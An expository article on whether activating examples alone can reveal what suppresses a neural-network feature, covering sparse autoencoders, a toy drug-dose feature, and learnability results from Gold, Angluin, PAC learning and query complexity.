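# Can activating examples alone show what suppresses a feature in a neural network?

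## What activating examples show, and what it means to suppress a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of numbers. Each number comes from a simple unit, called a neuron, which adds up weighted signals from earlier units. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. One of its most common methods is to run a large body of text or images through the network, collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and look for what they have in common. These examples show what activates the unit, but it is much less clear that they can show what keeps it inactive, because inputs that keep it inactive are never collected.

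### Features and their descriptions

Researchers at first described neurons one at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of many neurons. These often correspond more closely to a single thing. A feature is a neuron or direction whose activation researchers take to represent something about the input.

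The usual tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 of those features were active on any one token, a token being a word or a piece of one. They computed each feature's activation as

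activation = ReLU(w · x + b)

where x is the list of the model's internal activations, w holds the feature's learned weights and b is a learned constant. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. One of the resulting features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even in pictures.

An SAE's features come without descriptions, so someone has to write them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues automated this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025). They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 activating examples, which were 32-token passages where the feature's activation was above zero on at least one token. They gave these passages, with the active tokens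 marked, to a second language model, which wrote a short description of the feature. Finally, a scoring model used the description to predict which passages in a new set activated the feature.

A feature's description depends on which activating examples it is based on. Templeton and colleagues illustrated each feature with passages from the 20 inputs that activated it most. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from top examples tend to be concise and accurate about those examples, but miss much of what else activates the feature. Drawing examples evenly from all strengths of activation could make the description too broad to be informative.

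The routine goes back at least to 2023, when researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. They acknowledged in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text because it only records a correlation. The routine was still prominent in 2026, when Meng, Guo and colleagues objected in *SAEVerbalizer* that it summarizes what the examples share, which may not be what the feature represents.

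### Why a suppressed input looks like an irrelevant one

A unit with two inputs can show the problem. The input d is 1 when a text asks for the dose of a drug, and 0 otherwise. The input p is 1 when the text says a doctor prescribed the drug, and 0 otherwise. The unit computes 3d − 4p − 1 and passes the result through a ReLU.

| Text | d | p | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a dose | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
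| Asks for a dose and says a doctor prescribed the drug | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Gives a recipe for bread | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Says a doctor prescribed a drug, asks for no dose | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |

The bread recipe contains nothing that activates the unit. The dose request that mentions a prescription makes a positive contribution of 3, but a negative contribution of 4 cancels it. After the ReLU, the unit's activation is zero for both texts, so activations alone can't distinguish them. The totals before the ReLU carry more information, but they need careful interpretation, because the lowest total belongs to a text that would have left the unit at zero even without suppression.

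Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, distinguished the two kinds of zero by adding up the positive and negative contributions to a feature separately, before they cancel. For a feature that detects curves, patches of plain colour produced almost no excitation or inhibition. Other images produced large amounts of both, for instance when one curve excited the feature and a second curve elsewhere in the image inhibited it.

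Most widely used SAEs force activations to be zero or above, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, so the same information is lost in many SAEs that don't use a plain ReLU. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature. A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest scores on each input and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore be zero because other features outrank it, even though the evidence for it is still there. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in detail in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*.

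### What counts as a suppressor

Since an activation of zero has several possible causes, the definition of a suppressor has to rest on a comparison. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, supply one. They compare the activation on an input x that contains some concept with the activation on the same input without it. If

activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without the concept)

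then the presence of the concept lowers the activation, and they say that the neuron encodes the concept's absence. A suppressor is a cue that passes this test: adding it to an input lowers the feature's activation, sometimes to zero. Hesse and colleagues prove that a network can build such a unit from one positive and one negative connection, much as in the table above, and their experiments found the pattern in trained image networks.

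The test's result depends on the input. Adding a prescription to the bread recipe lowers the total from −1 to −5 but leaves the activation at zero, so testing on the recipe can't show that the prescription matters. An investigator has to start from an input that activates the feature. The test also doesn't identify the mechanism. In a TopK SAE, a cue that strengthens other features can push a feature out of the top k. The cue then counts as a suppressor even though no negative weight connects it to the feature.

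A cue can be missing from every activating example without suppressing anything. Requests for drug doses rarely appear alongside chess moves, so a collection of dose requests will probably contain no chess moves. But if someone pastes a line of chess moves in front of a dose request, the unit in the table still reads 2, because chess moves add nothing to its total. Hesse and colleagues raise this point against earlier work that matched neurons with logical formulas containing the word NOT. In those formulas, NOT meant that the neuron's active regions and the concept did not overlap in the test images. That is equally compatible with the concept suppressing the neuron and with the concept never appearing alongside whatever activates it.

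Suppression can also be partial. Suppose the weight on p were −1 instead of −4. A dose request that mentions a prescription would then total 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, half the activation of a plain dose request. The cue weakens the activation, but the input is still an activating example. Hamblin and colleagues describe an image feature like this, which stays moderately active when inhibited.

Someone who reads only activating examples can detect partial suppression if the sample includes weak ones. A list of the top 20 could easily miss it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better protocol for this, showing the describing model up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the activations above zero. A careful reader of such a sample might notice that the weaker passages keep mentioning prescriptions. With full suppression, the cue brings the activation down to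 zero, so the input is not among the activating examples and no way of sampling them can recover it. A threshold can have the same effect on a milder cue. If the researcher counts only activations above 1.5, passages with an activation of 1 are excluded too.

### A feature for drug doses

Suppose a feature in a language model behaves like the unit in the table, with full suppression. It fires on requests for a drug dose unless the text says that a doctor prescribed the drug. A researcher collects its 40 strongest examples, which are all questions such as how much ibuprofen an adult can take in a day or how much cough syrup to give a six-year-old. A language model reads them and describes the feature as "requests for a drug dose".

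That description fits all 40 examples, but it is too broad because it also covers some inputs that do not activate the feature. More activating examples cannot reveal this error, since every input that activates the feature is a request for a drug dose. Learning theorists have proved this point in general form. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a description as the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that match it. The drug-dose feature activates only on matching inputs, but not on all of them.

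Some checks test only whether the texts that activate a feature match its description. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well the text matched the proposed description for roughly 1,000 activations of each of several features. The drug-dose description would do very well on such a test, because every text in it would be a dose request. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that it was harder to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that matches its description.

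Scoring a description on random inactive passages is unlikely to expose a rare mistake. Huang, Geiger and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring method they examined used five top examples and five random ones. If n per cent of passages contain "2001", the chance that the five random examples expose the mistake is about 5n per cent, and n is tiny in any large body of text. The same arithmetic applies to the drug-dose feature. The protocol in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests descriptions on up to 50 activating and 50 random inactive passages. If one passage in 100,000 asks for a dose and mentions a prescription, the chance that the 50 random passages include one is about 1 in 2,000. The protocol also tests harder cases, which are inactive passages on which a similar feature fires.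 These are more likely to include the exception, but only if the SAE contains a suitable similar feature.

Drawing test sentences from the description itself makes the test much stricter. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under the older method. On average, a neuron activated on only 64 per cent of the sentences that matched its description, and the descriptions missed half of the text that did activate the neurons. These failures need not come from suppressors, since a description may simply be poor, but they show that a neuron can often stay inactive on matching text even when its description scores highly.

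Hidden exceptions like the one in the drug-dose example occur in practice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined an SAE feature in the language model Gemma-2-2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short". Instead, another feature, specific to "short", activated and supplied the first-letter information. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and attribute it to SAE training, which penalises the number or size of active features and so favours using one feature for "short" where two would be more natural.

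They reproduced the effect in a toy setting with four known signals. When signal 1 appeared only alongside signal 0, the SAE learned a feature that fired on signal 0 except when signal 1 was present. This feature has the same logical form as the drug-dose feature, but its suppressor is known exactly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same defect with a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

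The model could still spell "short". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that an inactive feature does not mean the information is absent. They rate the evidence for a feature's description as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and as moderate if the description makes correct predictions on unseen active and inactive examples. Stronger evidence requires tests on inputs chosen to be difficult.

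### Two readings of the question

Someone who asks whether activating examples alone can show what suppresses a feature may mean whether they show which inputs activate it. In that case, "requests for a drug dose that do not mention a prescription" is a complete answer for the drug-dose feature, regardless of why the feature is inactive on other inputs.

The question may also be the more demanding one of whether activating examples reveal what causes the feature to stay inactive. Suppose that, in the available data, dose requests mention a prescription exactly when they name a pharmacy. Then "dose requests that mention no prescription" and "dose requests that name no pharmacy" pick out the same texts, and both descriptions sort the data without error. To find out which cue suppresses the feature, someone has to add the name of a pharmacy to a dose request that mentions no prescription and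 measure the activation. Knowing the activation on every possible input would remove this difficulty, because those inputs would include the comparison that defines a suppressor, but no body of text comes close to covering them all. Even then, the activations would not show whether a negative weight or a stronger rival feature had produced the zero.

Which reading matters depends on what the feature is used for. Someone using the drug-dose feature as an alarm mostly needs to know when it will activate, while someone explaining a model's behaviour often needs to know the cause. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, features that represent familiar people and things suppress features that represent being unable to answer a question. Explaining why the model invents an answer in a particular case requires finding out what suppressed the "can't answer" features. But Ameisen and colleagues'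 diagrams of a model's computation leave those features out by default, because the diagrams include only active features.

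## Proofs about which exceptions can be learned from positive examples

Every activating example fits the description "requests for a drug dose", so no number of them could have corrected it. A better method of choosing descriptions might still find the right one from the same examples. In 1967, E. Mark Gold formalized the problem of learning a language from its sentences alone, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when this is possible. Their results apply to features because a feature defines a set of inputs that activate it, just as a language defines a set of sentences.

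### Gold's model and Angluin's condition

Gold's model starts with a class of candidate sets, one of which is the target. The examples are members of the target. They arrive one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member must eventually appear. A learner is any rule that turns the examples so far into a guess at the target. The rule can depend on the class but not on which set is the target. The learner identifies the target in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on. It identifies the class if it does this for every set in the class and every order of examples. For a feature, the examples are activating examples, and the class contains every description the investigator is prepared to consider. These data are positive-only because no example is labeled "inactive".

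Gold proved that no learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. The difficulty comes from how the candidate sets are nested inside one another. Many later writers blamed the complexity of the sets instead, which *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) shows is a mistake. A class with a single member is trivial to learn, however complex that member is, because the learner can guess it every time.

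Angluin's condition is about this nesting. Each set L in the class must have a tell-tale, which is a finite subset T of L that no smaller set in the class also contains. In symbols, there must be no L′ in the class with

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L

where ⊊ means that L′ is part of L but not all of it. Once T has appeared, a learner that guesses L can't be guessing too broadly, since no smaller candidate inside L fits the examples.

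Tell-tales are enough because the learner can number the candidates and always guess the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Any wrong candidate before the target on the list either lacks some member of the target or is strictly larger than the target. In the first case, the missing member eventually appears and rules the candidate out. In the second, the target can't contain the candidate's whole tell-tale, so the tell-tale never appears in full. The learner therefore eventually rejects every wrong candidate before the target and settles on the target. The argument works for any countable class, meaning one whose sets can be numbered in this way. Sets that can be described in words always form such a class.

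Gold's result follows because the infinite set has no tell-tale. Any finite sample from it is also one of the finite sets in the class.

### A set with one exception

Let A be an infinite set of contexts, such as all possible requests for a drug dose. Let the class contain A and, for every context b in A, the set "A except b". Suppose T is a tell-tale for A. Since T is finite and A is infinite, some b in A lies outside T. Then "A except b" contains all of T and is a proper subset of A, which contradicts the definition of a tell-tale. So A has no tell-tale, and no learner identifies the class.

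*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives a direct proof for the whole numbers that shows how a learner fails. Here is the proof in terms of contexts.

1. List the contexts of A in some order, pick a context b₁, and show the learner the rest of A in that order. If the learner never guesses "A except b₁", it has failed on that target and the proof is finished.
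2. Otherwise, wait until it does. Then show it the earliest context on the list that it has not yet seen.
3. The learner has still seen only finitely many contexts, so pick a new b₂ that it has not seen and carry on as though the target were "A except b₂". Again it must eventually guess that set.
4. Repeat this forever, with a new exception each time.

Each round shows the earliest missing context, so every context in A eventually appears, and the target is A. But the learner guesses something other than A infinitely many times. A learner that always guesses A also fails, because it is wrong on every target that has an exception.

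This result depends on A itself belonging to the class. An investigator who already knows that exactly one context is missing can keep guessing the first context on the list that has not yet appeared. Every context before the true exception eventually appears and the exception never does, so the guess settles on it. Positive examples can therefore identify an exception that is known to exist, but they can't show whether one exists.

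Charikar and colleagues study learners that may make several guesses at once and need only one of them to be right. Two guesses are enough for this class: one is always A, and the other is A without the first context that has not yet appeared. But the pair always amounts to "no exception, or this one", so it doesn't settle whether there is an exception, which is what an investigator wants to know. If the class also contains every set with two contexts missing, two guesses are no longer enough.

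### From single contexts to cues

A suppressor usually silences a feature in many contexts, so we have to repeat the argument with cues. Let A again be the set of dose requests, and suppose at most one cue suppresses the feature. The candidates are "dose requests" and, for each cue on an infinite list, "dose requests unless they contain this cue". Assume every cue occurs in at least one possible dose request.

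A finite sample of dose requests contains only finitely many of the cues, so some cue occurs in none of them. The description "dose requests unless they contain this cue" fits the whole sample and covers fewer inputs than "dose requests", so "dose requests" has no tell-tale. Each new activating example can rule out the cues it contains as suppressors, but infinitely many others always remain, so positive examples never establish that there is no suppressor.

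Angluin also showed that every candidate set has a tell-tale if each example belongs to only finitely many candidate sets. *Positive Characteristic Sets for Relational Pattern Languages* (Mousawi and Zilles, 2025) uses this result for rules that generate text from patterns. Open-ended suppression doesn't meet this condition, because a single dose request is compatible with suppression by any of the infinitely many cues that it doesn't contain.

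The outlook changes if the investigator can write down a complete list of k possible suppressors. Any number of them may now be real, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. For a set S of suppressors, the feature activates on

F(S) = the contexts in A that contain no cue from S

An activating example that contains a cue proves that the cue is not a suppressor, at least under this simple rule. The tell-tale for F(S) therefore needs at most one activating example for each harmless cue, or k minus the number of suppressors, and fewer if one example contains several harmless cues. The learner guesses the smallest set of activating inputs consistent with the examples, so it treats every cue on the list as a suppressor until the cue appears in an activating example.

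Suppose the list contains a prescription, a pharmacy and a child patient, and only the prescription suppresses the feature.

| Activating example | Cues still under suspicion |
|---|---|
| A plain dose request | Prescription, pharmacy, child |
| A dose request that names a pharmacy | Prescription, child |
| A dose request for a child | Prescription |

After three examples the guess is right, but the learner can't tell from them that it is final. The learner would have seen the same examples if prescriptions were harmless and had not come up yet.

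The learner that succeeds starts with the narrowest description that fits and widens it, whereas the description routines in the previous section tend to arrive at the broadest. Its early descriptions would be tedious to read because they would list many cues that do nothing. But a later activating example can show that a listed cue doesn't suppress the feature, while no activating example can show that a description is missing an exception.

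A learner can find the right set without determining the cause, as in the previous section's pharmacy example. If pharmacies occurred in dose requests only alongside prescriptions, the learner would identify the set correctly but would not rule out the pharmacy as the cause.

### When the cue never meets the trigger

Gold's model guarantees that every activating input eventually appears, but a real collection of text may not include them all. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, study what happens without this guarantee. In one of their examples, each candidate is the set of all natural numbers except one. If the missing number is odd and the learner only ever sees even numbers, it cannot determine which number is missing. If all the members were sure to appear, the problem would be solvable because every candidate has an exception.

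For a feature, the corresponding case is a cue that never occurs together with the trigger in the data, like the chess moves in the previous section. Two rules for the feature then make these predictions:

| Input | Rule: dose request | Rule: dose request unless there are chess moves | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose request only | Active | Active | Yes |
| Chess moves only | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |
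| Neither | Inactive | Inactive | Yes |
| Both | Active | Inactive | Never |

The rules agree on every input in the data, so recording all the inactive inputs as well would not show which rule is correct. To find out, someone has to write an input on which the rules differ, such as a dose request with chess moves in it, and run the network on it.

Kleinberg and Wei also prove that a learner can eventually guess sets that lie entirely inside the target, even when the data leave out infinitely many of its members, provided that the learner may take the overlap of several candidates. In the example with the missing number, the learner could exclude every unseen number up to 10, then up to 11, and so on. After finitely many steps it excludes the missing number, and its guesses stay inside the target from then on. The same strategy with cues would produce a description such as "dose requests that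 contain none of the following untested cues". An investigator who mainly wants to avoid claiming too much could reasonably prefer this to a broad description, though the learner can never tell when it has excluded enough.

### Rules with more than one condition

Suppose a feature activates when a text contains exactly one of two cues, say a drug name and a chemical formula. Each cue triggers the feature on its own and suppresses it when the other is present. The activating examples never contain both cues, but they also fit the broader rule "at least one of the two". If the class of possible rules contains only these two, positive examples are enough to learn either one. The learner guesses "exactly one" and switches to "at least one" if an example with both cues arrives.

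Larger rules of this kind can even be easy to learn. Suppose there are m known cues, and the feature activates when an odd number of the cues in some hidden, non-empty group are present. Every such rule activates on exactly half of the 2ᵐ combinations of cues, so no rule's activating set can contain another's, and positive examples are enough to identify the group. Only m well-chosen examples are needed, because each gives one equation about which cues are in the group. But the same feature can become impossible to identify from positive examples if the investigator must also consider broader rules. For a group of two cues, for example, the rule "at least one of the two is present" also fits every positive example.

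A rule of the form "A unless B, except when C" causes a different problem. Suppose that a prescription suppresses the drug-dose feature unless the text says that the prescription is forged. Some activating examples will then mention prescriptions, so a learner that rules out every cue in an activating example as a suppressor would wrongly rule out prescriptions. To rule out a cue correctly, the learner needs an activating example that contains the cue and nothing that might have cancelled its suppression.

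With a short known list of cues, there may well be an activating example that mentions a prescription and contains no other cue. With an open-ended list, and with any finite number of cancelling cues allowed, there may not be, because every real text that mentions a prescription also contains other things. For any finite sample, the learner can pick one other cue from each text that mentions a prescription and suppose that those cues cancelled the suppression. The resulting rule fits the sample and is narrower than "dose requests", so the broad description again has no tell-tale. The positive examples therefore can't rule out mentions of a prescription as a suppressor, even when they contain such mentions.

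### What labelled negatives add

Gold also considered learners that receive every possible input, each labeled as belonging to the target or not. These labels provide direct negative evidence, which makes every countable class identifiable. The learner numbers the candidates and guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate disagrees with the target on some input, so the learner rules it out when that input arrives with its label.

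A computer can do this if a single procedure decides, for any candidate and any input, whether the input belongs to the candidate. This condition rules out some classes. Johnson reports Gold's result that no computable learner identifies the class of all sets with decidable membership, even when each example is labeled as in or out of the set. Lists of cues in text meet the condition.

For a class like "A" and "A except b", a single labelled negative is enough to decide between the candidates. According to Mousawi and Zilles, labelled examples always allow each candidate to be given a finite sample that it fits, such that for any two candidates, at least one does not fit the other's sample. With positive examples only, this is possible exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale.

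Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a closely related result about false statements. Their detector sees examples from an unknown target set of true statements, can check whether a language model would output a given statement, and must eventually decide correctly whether all of the model's possible outputs are true. They prove that a detector can do this from true examples alone exactly when the class of possible target sets is identifiable, a condition that most classes of interest fail.

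In the easy half of the proof, a learner that has identified the target can search all possible statements for one that the model outputs and the target lacks. In the other half, the learner treats each candidate set as if it were a model's output and runs the detector on it. Positive examples eliminate every candidate that doesn't contain the whole target, and the detector eliminates those that contain anything outside it, so only the target remains.

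Their theorem places no restriction on the tested set, so it also applies to a description of a feature. The target is then the set of inputs that activate the feature, and the tested set is the set of inputs that the description covers. The question of whether the model ever outputs a falsehood becomes whether the description is too broad. Over a whole class of possible features, checking a given description from activating examples alone is therefore no easier than finding the right one.

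Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is possible for every countable class if errors are labelled. The method checks whether the model outputs any statement labelled false. They take this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. That conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, which assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label, a condition that no human feedback meets.

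A learner with labels correctly settles on A when the target is A with no exceptions, but at every stage some unseen context could still turn out to be inactive. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter kind of success for learners that must produce new members of the target. The learner must recognise from its own data that its current output is valid for every remaining candidate. No learner can meet that standard for "A" and "A except b" when the target is A, even if it can choose which contexts to ask about, because after any finite number of answers, each context it has not asked about could still be the exception. So even an investigator who can run the network at will can rule out only a finite list of suppressors.

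### How many queries it takes

A query runs the network on an input the investigator chooses. Suppose one of 1,000 listed cues suppresses a feature. The investigator starts with a dose request that activates the feature and inserts 500 of the cues at once. If the activation drops to zero, the suppressor is among those 500, and otherwise it is among the other 500. Each further query halves the number of remaining candidates, so ten queries are enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten are also enough to detect that there is no suppressor, because that adds only one more possibility.

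The calculation assumes that cues act independently, so that a suppressor works whatever else is in the text and harmless cues remain harmless together. A text with 500 insertions is also a very unusual input. In a TopK SAE, the insertions could together push the feature out of the top k even if none would alone, and the investigator would then search for a single suppressor that does not exist.

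If two cues suppress the feature only when both are present, testing one cue at a time will not reveal them. With 1,000 cues, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Testing half the cues at a time can also fail, because the two cues may fall into different halves, and then neither half suppresses the feature.

If extra cues never undo the suppression, the investigator still doesn't need to test every pair. The investigator can order the cues and use binary search to find the smallest n for which the first n cues together silence the feature. Cue n must belong to the pair. The investigator then keeps cue n in the text and searches the earlier cues for its partner in the same way. Each search takes at most ten queries, so twenty are enough once the investigator knows that all 1,000 cues together silence the feature. A single cue that cancels the suppression, like the forged prescription,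 can make both searches give wrong results.

When any combination of the cues may be suppressors, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, so even an investigator who halves them with each query needs 1,000 queries in the worst case, one for each cue. Near-miss negatives, which closely resemble activating examples but leave the feature inactive, can reduce this number greatly. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) calculate the reduction in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*. In their model, each query returns the label of the chosen input and also a similar input with the opposite label. They count how many queries a learner needs in the worst case to identify a rule over m yes-or-no variables.

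One of their classes consists of rules that require every variable in some group to be true. If each variable means "this cue is absent", these are exactly the rules for a feature with any combination of independent suppressors. With m cues, learning the rule takes m ordinary queries. If the learner can request an opposite example within a distance it chooses, the number of queries grows with the logarithm of m. If it receives the closest opposite example, one query is enough. That query is a dose request containing all m cues. The closest activating input is the same request with only the suppressors removed, so comparing the two reveals every suppressor.

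Someone investigating a real network has nobody to supply the closest opposite example and must use extra queries to find it. The savings also depend heavily on the form of the rule. Mansouri and colleagues show that rules about odd numbers of cues still need at least m − 1 queries, because changing any one cue in the hidden group flips the result and the learner may receive a change to the same cue every time. Rules with exceptions to exceptions can need far more. When such rules may involve all m variables, some need at least 2ᵐ⁻² − 1 queries (262,143 for 20 variables), even with the closest opposite example each time. This bound concerns long rules in which an exception can depend on a particular combination of nearly all the variables. A rule with three known cues needs at most eight queries, one for each combination.

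### Pairs and annotations

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines a weaker signal than a labelled negative. The learner receives pairs of inputs and knows that exactly one input in each pair belongs to the target, but not which one. If the target is "A except b" and the inputs all come from A, every correct pair must contain b, the only input outside the target. Two different pairs are enough to identify b, because it is the only input they share.

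Pairs also tolerate mistakes that ruin positive-only data. If one activating example may be wrong, the learner could see every context in A, including the exception, and these examples would fit every possible exception equally well. With pairs, the learner can guess the input missing from the fewest pairs. In a small illustration by Li and colleagues, one of six pairs is wrong. The true exception is missing from one pair, while every other input that appears is missing from four or five. They prove that the method succeeds with any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

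However, if the feature activates on every context in A, no correct pair exists, because a pair needs one context that activates the feature and one that doesn't. Unlabelled pairs are also not always better than positive examples. When two candidate sets have no members in common, one activating example is enough to tell which is correct, but a stream of pairs with one member from each set fits both. This ambiguity need not arise in practice, because an investigator who runs the network on a pair learns which input activated the feature.

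Another way round Gold's result is to attach more information to the positive examples. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026) prove that every countable class can be identified with no negative examples if each successive stage of a text, read from left to right, is marked with a suitable colour. One more colour than there are symbols in the alphabet is enough. For the class of "A" and "A except b", two colours would be enough, with every example marked red if the target is A and blue if it has an exception. The learner would then know whether to look for an exception, and could find it by always guessing the first context, in some fixed ordering of A, that has not yet appeared.

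The colours work because someone who knows the target chose them to be informative. The theorem shows that helpful annotations exist, but not that a network's ordinary records contain them. Activation strength, the most readily available annotation, can be useless. The unit in the previous section has an activation of 2 on every activating example, and would have the same activation on those examples if the weight on prescriptions were zero. The weight distinguishes the two cases, but reading it requires looking inside the network.

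### What the limit leaves out

Success in the limit sets no bound on how many examples the learner needs. Johnson shows that almost nothing would be learnable if such a bound were required. If two candidates share even one example, the first n examples could all be repeats of it, for any n, and the learner would have no basis for choosing between them. So a positive result, such as the one for a known list of k cues, does not guarantee that 40 examples are enough for a describing model.

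In this model, a description must also be exactly right. One that is wrong about one dose request in a billion fails, just as one that is wrong about half of them does. This standard is far too strict for many purposes, but it is more reasonable when the rare case is the reason for examining the feature, as it might be for someone who wants to know whether an alarm can be silenced.

Finally, a learner has to succeed for every order of examples, however contrived. Some writers on language learning have proposed that a learner could treat the continued absence of an expected sentence as evidence against it. Johnson replies that such a learner is still a rule from examples to guesses, so Gold's theorem covers it and some order of examples will defeat it. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* that drawing the examples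 at random doesn't make more classes identifiable either, so long as the learner must cope with whatever probabilities the source has. But an investigator often knows something about those probabilities. A rule that starts to suspect that prescriptions are an exception after 1,000 dose requests without one may be quite reliable if prescriptions normally appear in one request in ten, but it is worthless if they appear in one in a million.

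## Inferring a suppressor from how often a cue is missing

An investigator usually has an easier task than Gold's learner, because the activating examples can come from a random sample of text and a description that is wrong about one input in a thousand may be good enough. Theorists can then say how many examples a learner needs. The absence of a cue can also be evidence, because a random sample should contain the cues that are common among activating inputs. Researchers who study language learning call this indirect negative evidence.

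### Learning from a random sample

The usual framework for such questions is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the version with only positive examples. Inputs come from an unknown probability distribution D, and the target is an unknown member of a known class of sets. The learner receives n independent draws from the part of D inside the target, then outputs a set. The error is the probability that a new input from D is in exactly one of the output and the target. The class is learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number of examples guarantees an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every target and every distribution.

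For a feature, D is the distribution of text the network receives. The learner sees only passages that activate the feature, but each inactive passage that an overbroad description covers still counts as an error.

The standard method is the closure learner, which outputs the intersection of all candidates that contain every example so far. The target is one of those candidates, so the output lies inside the target, and the learner's only mistakes are activating inputs that it leaves out. Whether these mistakes become rare depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. A class shatters a group of inputs if, for every selection from the group, some set in the class contains the selected inputs and none of the others in the group. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

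A class of sets is learnable from labelled positive and negative examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the learner may output a set outside the class, it can learn from positive examples alone exactly when the finite intersections of the class's members also form a class of finite VC dimension. This result dates from 1989 and is now a textbook exercise.

The class of "A" and "A except b" meets one of the two conditions but not the other. Its VC dimension is 1, because no set in it leaves out two contexts. But intersections of its sets can leave out any finite group of contexts, so they shatter groups of every size. The class is therefore not learnable from positive examples.

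For example, suppose the activating inputs are spread evenly over a million contexts and the learner sees 1,000 of them. If the target is A, a good learner must predict activation on almost all the contexts it hasn't seen. Now suppose the target excludes one random context b, which makes up half of all text. The activating examples look the same as before, so the learner will very probably predict activation on b and be wrong half the time. More examples don't help, because the same argument works with more contexts.

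### Lists of cues and threshold units

A fixed list of k possible suppressors passes the test. If one description rules out prescriptions and another rules out pharmacies, their intersection rules out both, which is also a description in the class. The class has 2ᵏ descriptions, too few to shatter more than k inputs, so its VC dimension is at most k. The closure learner is then the elimination rule from the previous section, which treats every listed cue as a suppressor until the cue appears in an activating example.

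Suppose the investigator draws n + 1 random activating examples and hides one at random. The elimination rule gets the hidden example wrong only if that example contains a cue that none of the other n contain. Each cue can be unique to at most one of the n + 1 examples, so with k cues the chance of a mistake is at most k/(n + 1). With 100 cues and 9,999 examples, the average error is at most 1 per cent.

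For a class of VC dimension d that is closed under intersection, the closure learner needs a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it sees negative examples. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) points out that the closure learner ignores any negative examples it has.

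Threshold units are much harder to learn. A threshold unit is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some value. SAE features with a plain ReLU have this form, since ReLU(w · x + b) is above zero exactly when w · x exceeds −b. The inputs that activate the unit form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In two dimensions, half-spaces are half-planes, which have a VC dimension of 3. But their intersections include polygons with any number of corners. Given any set of points on a circle, a polygon with some of them as its corners leaves out the rest. The intersections therefore have infinite VC dimension, so half-planes are not learnable from positive examples, and neither are half-spaces in higher dimensions.

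For half-planes, the closure learner outputs the convex hull of its examples, the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. If the activating inputs are spread around a circle, the hull of 1,000 examples contains none of the circle's other points, so the learner misses nearly every new activating input. A learner that also counts points outside the hull as activating may include inputs that don't activate the feature, because a line can cut off any unseen point of the circle while leaving all the examples on the active side.

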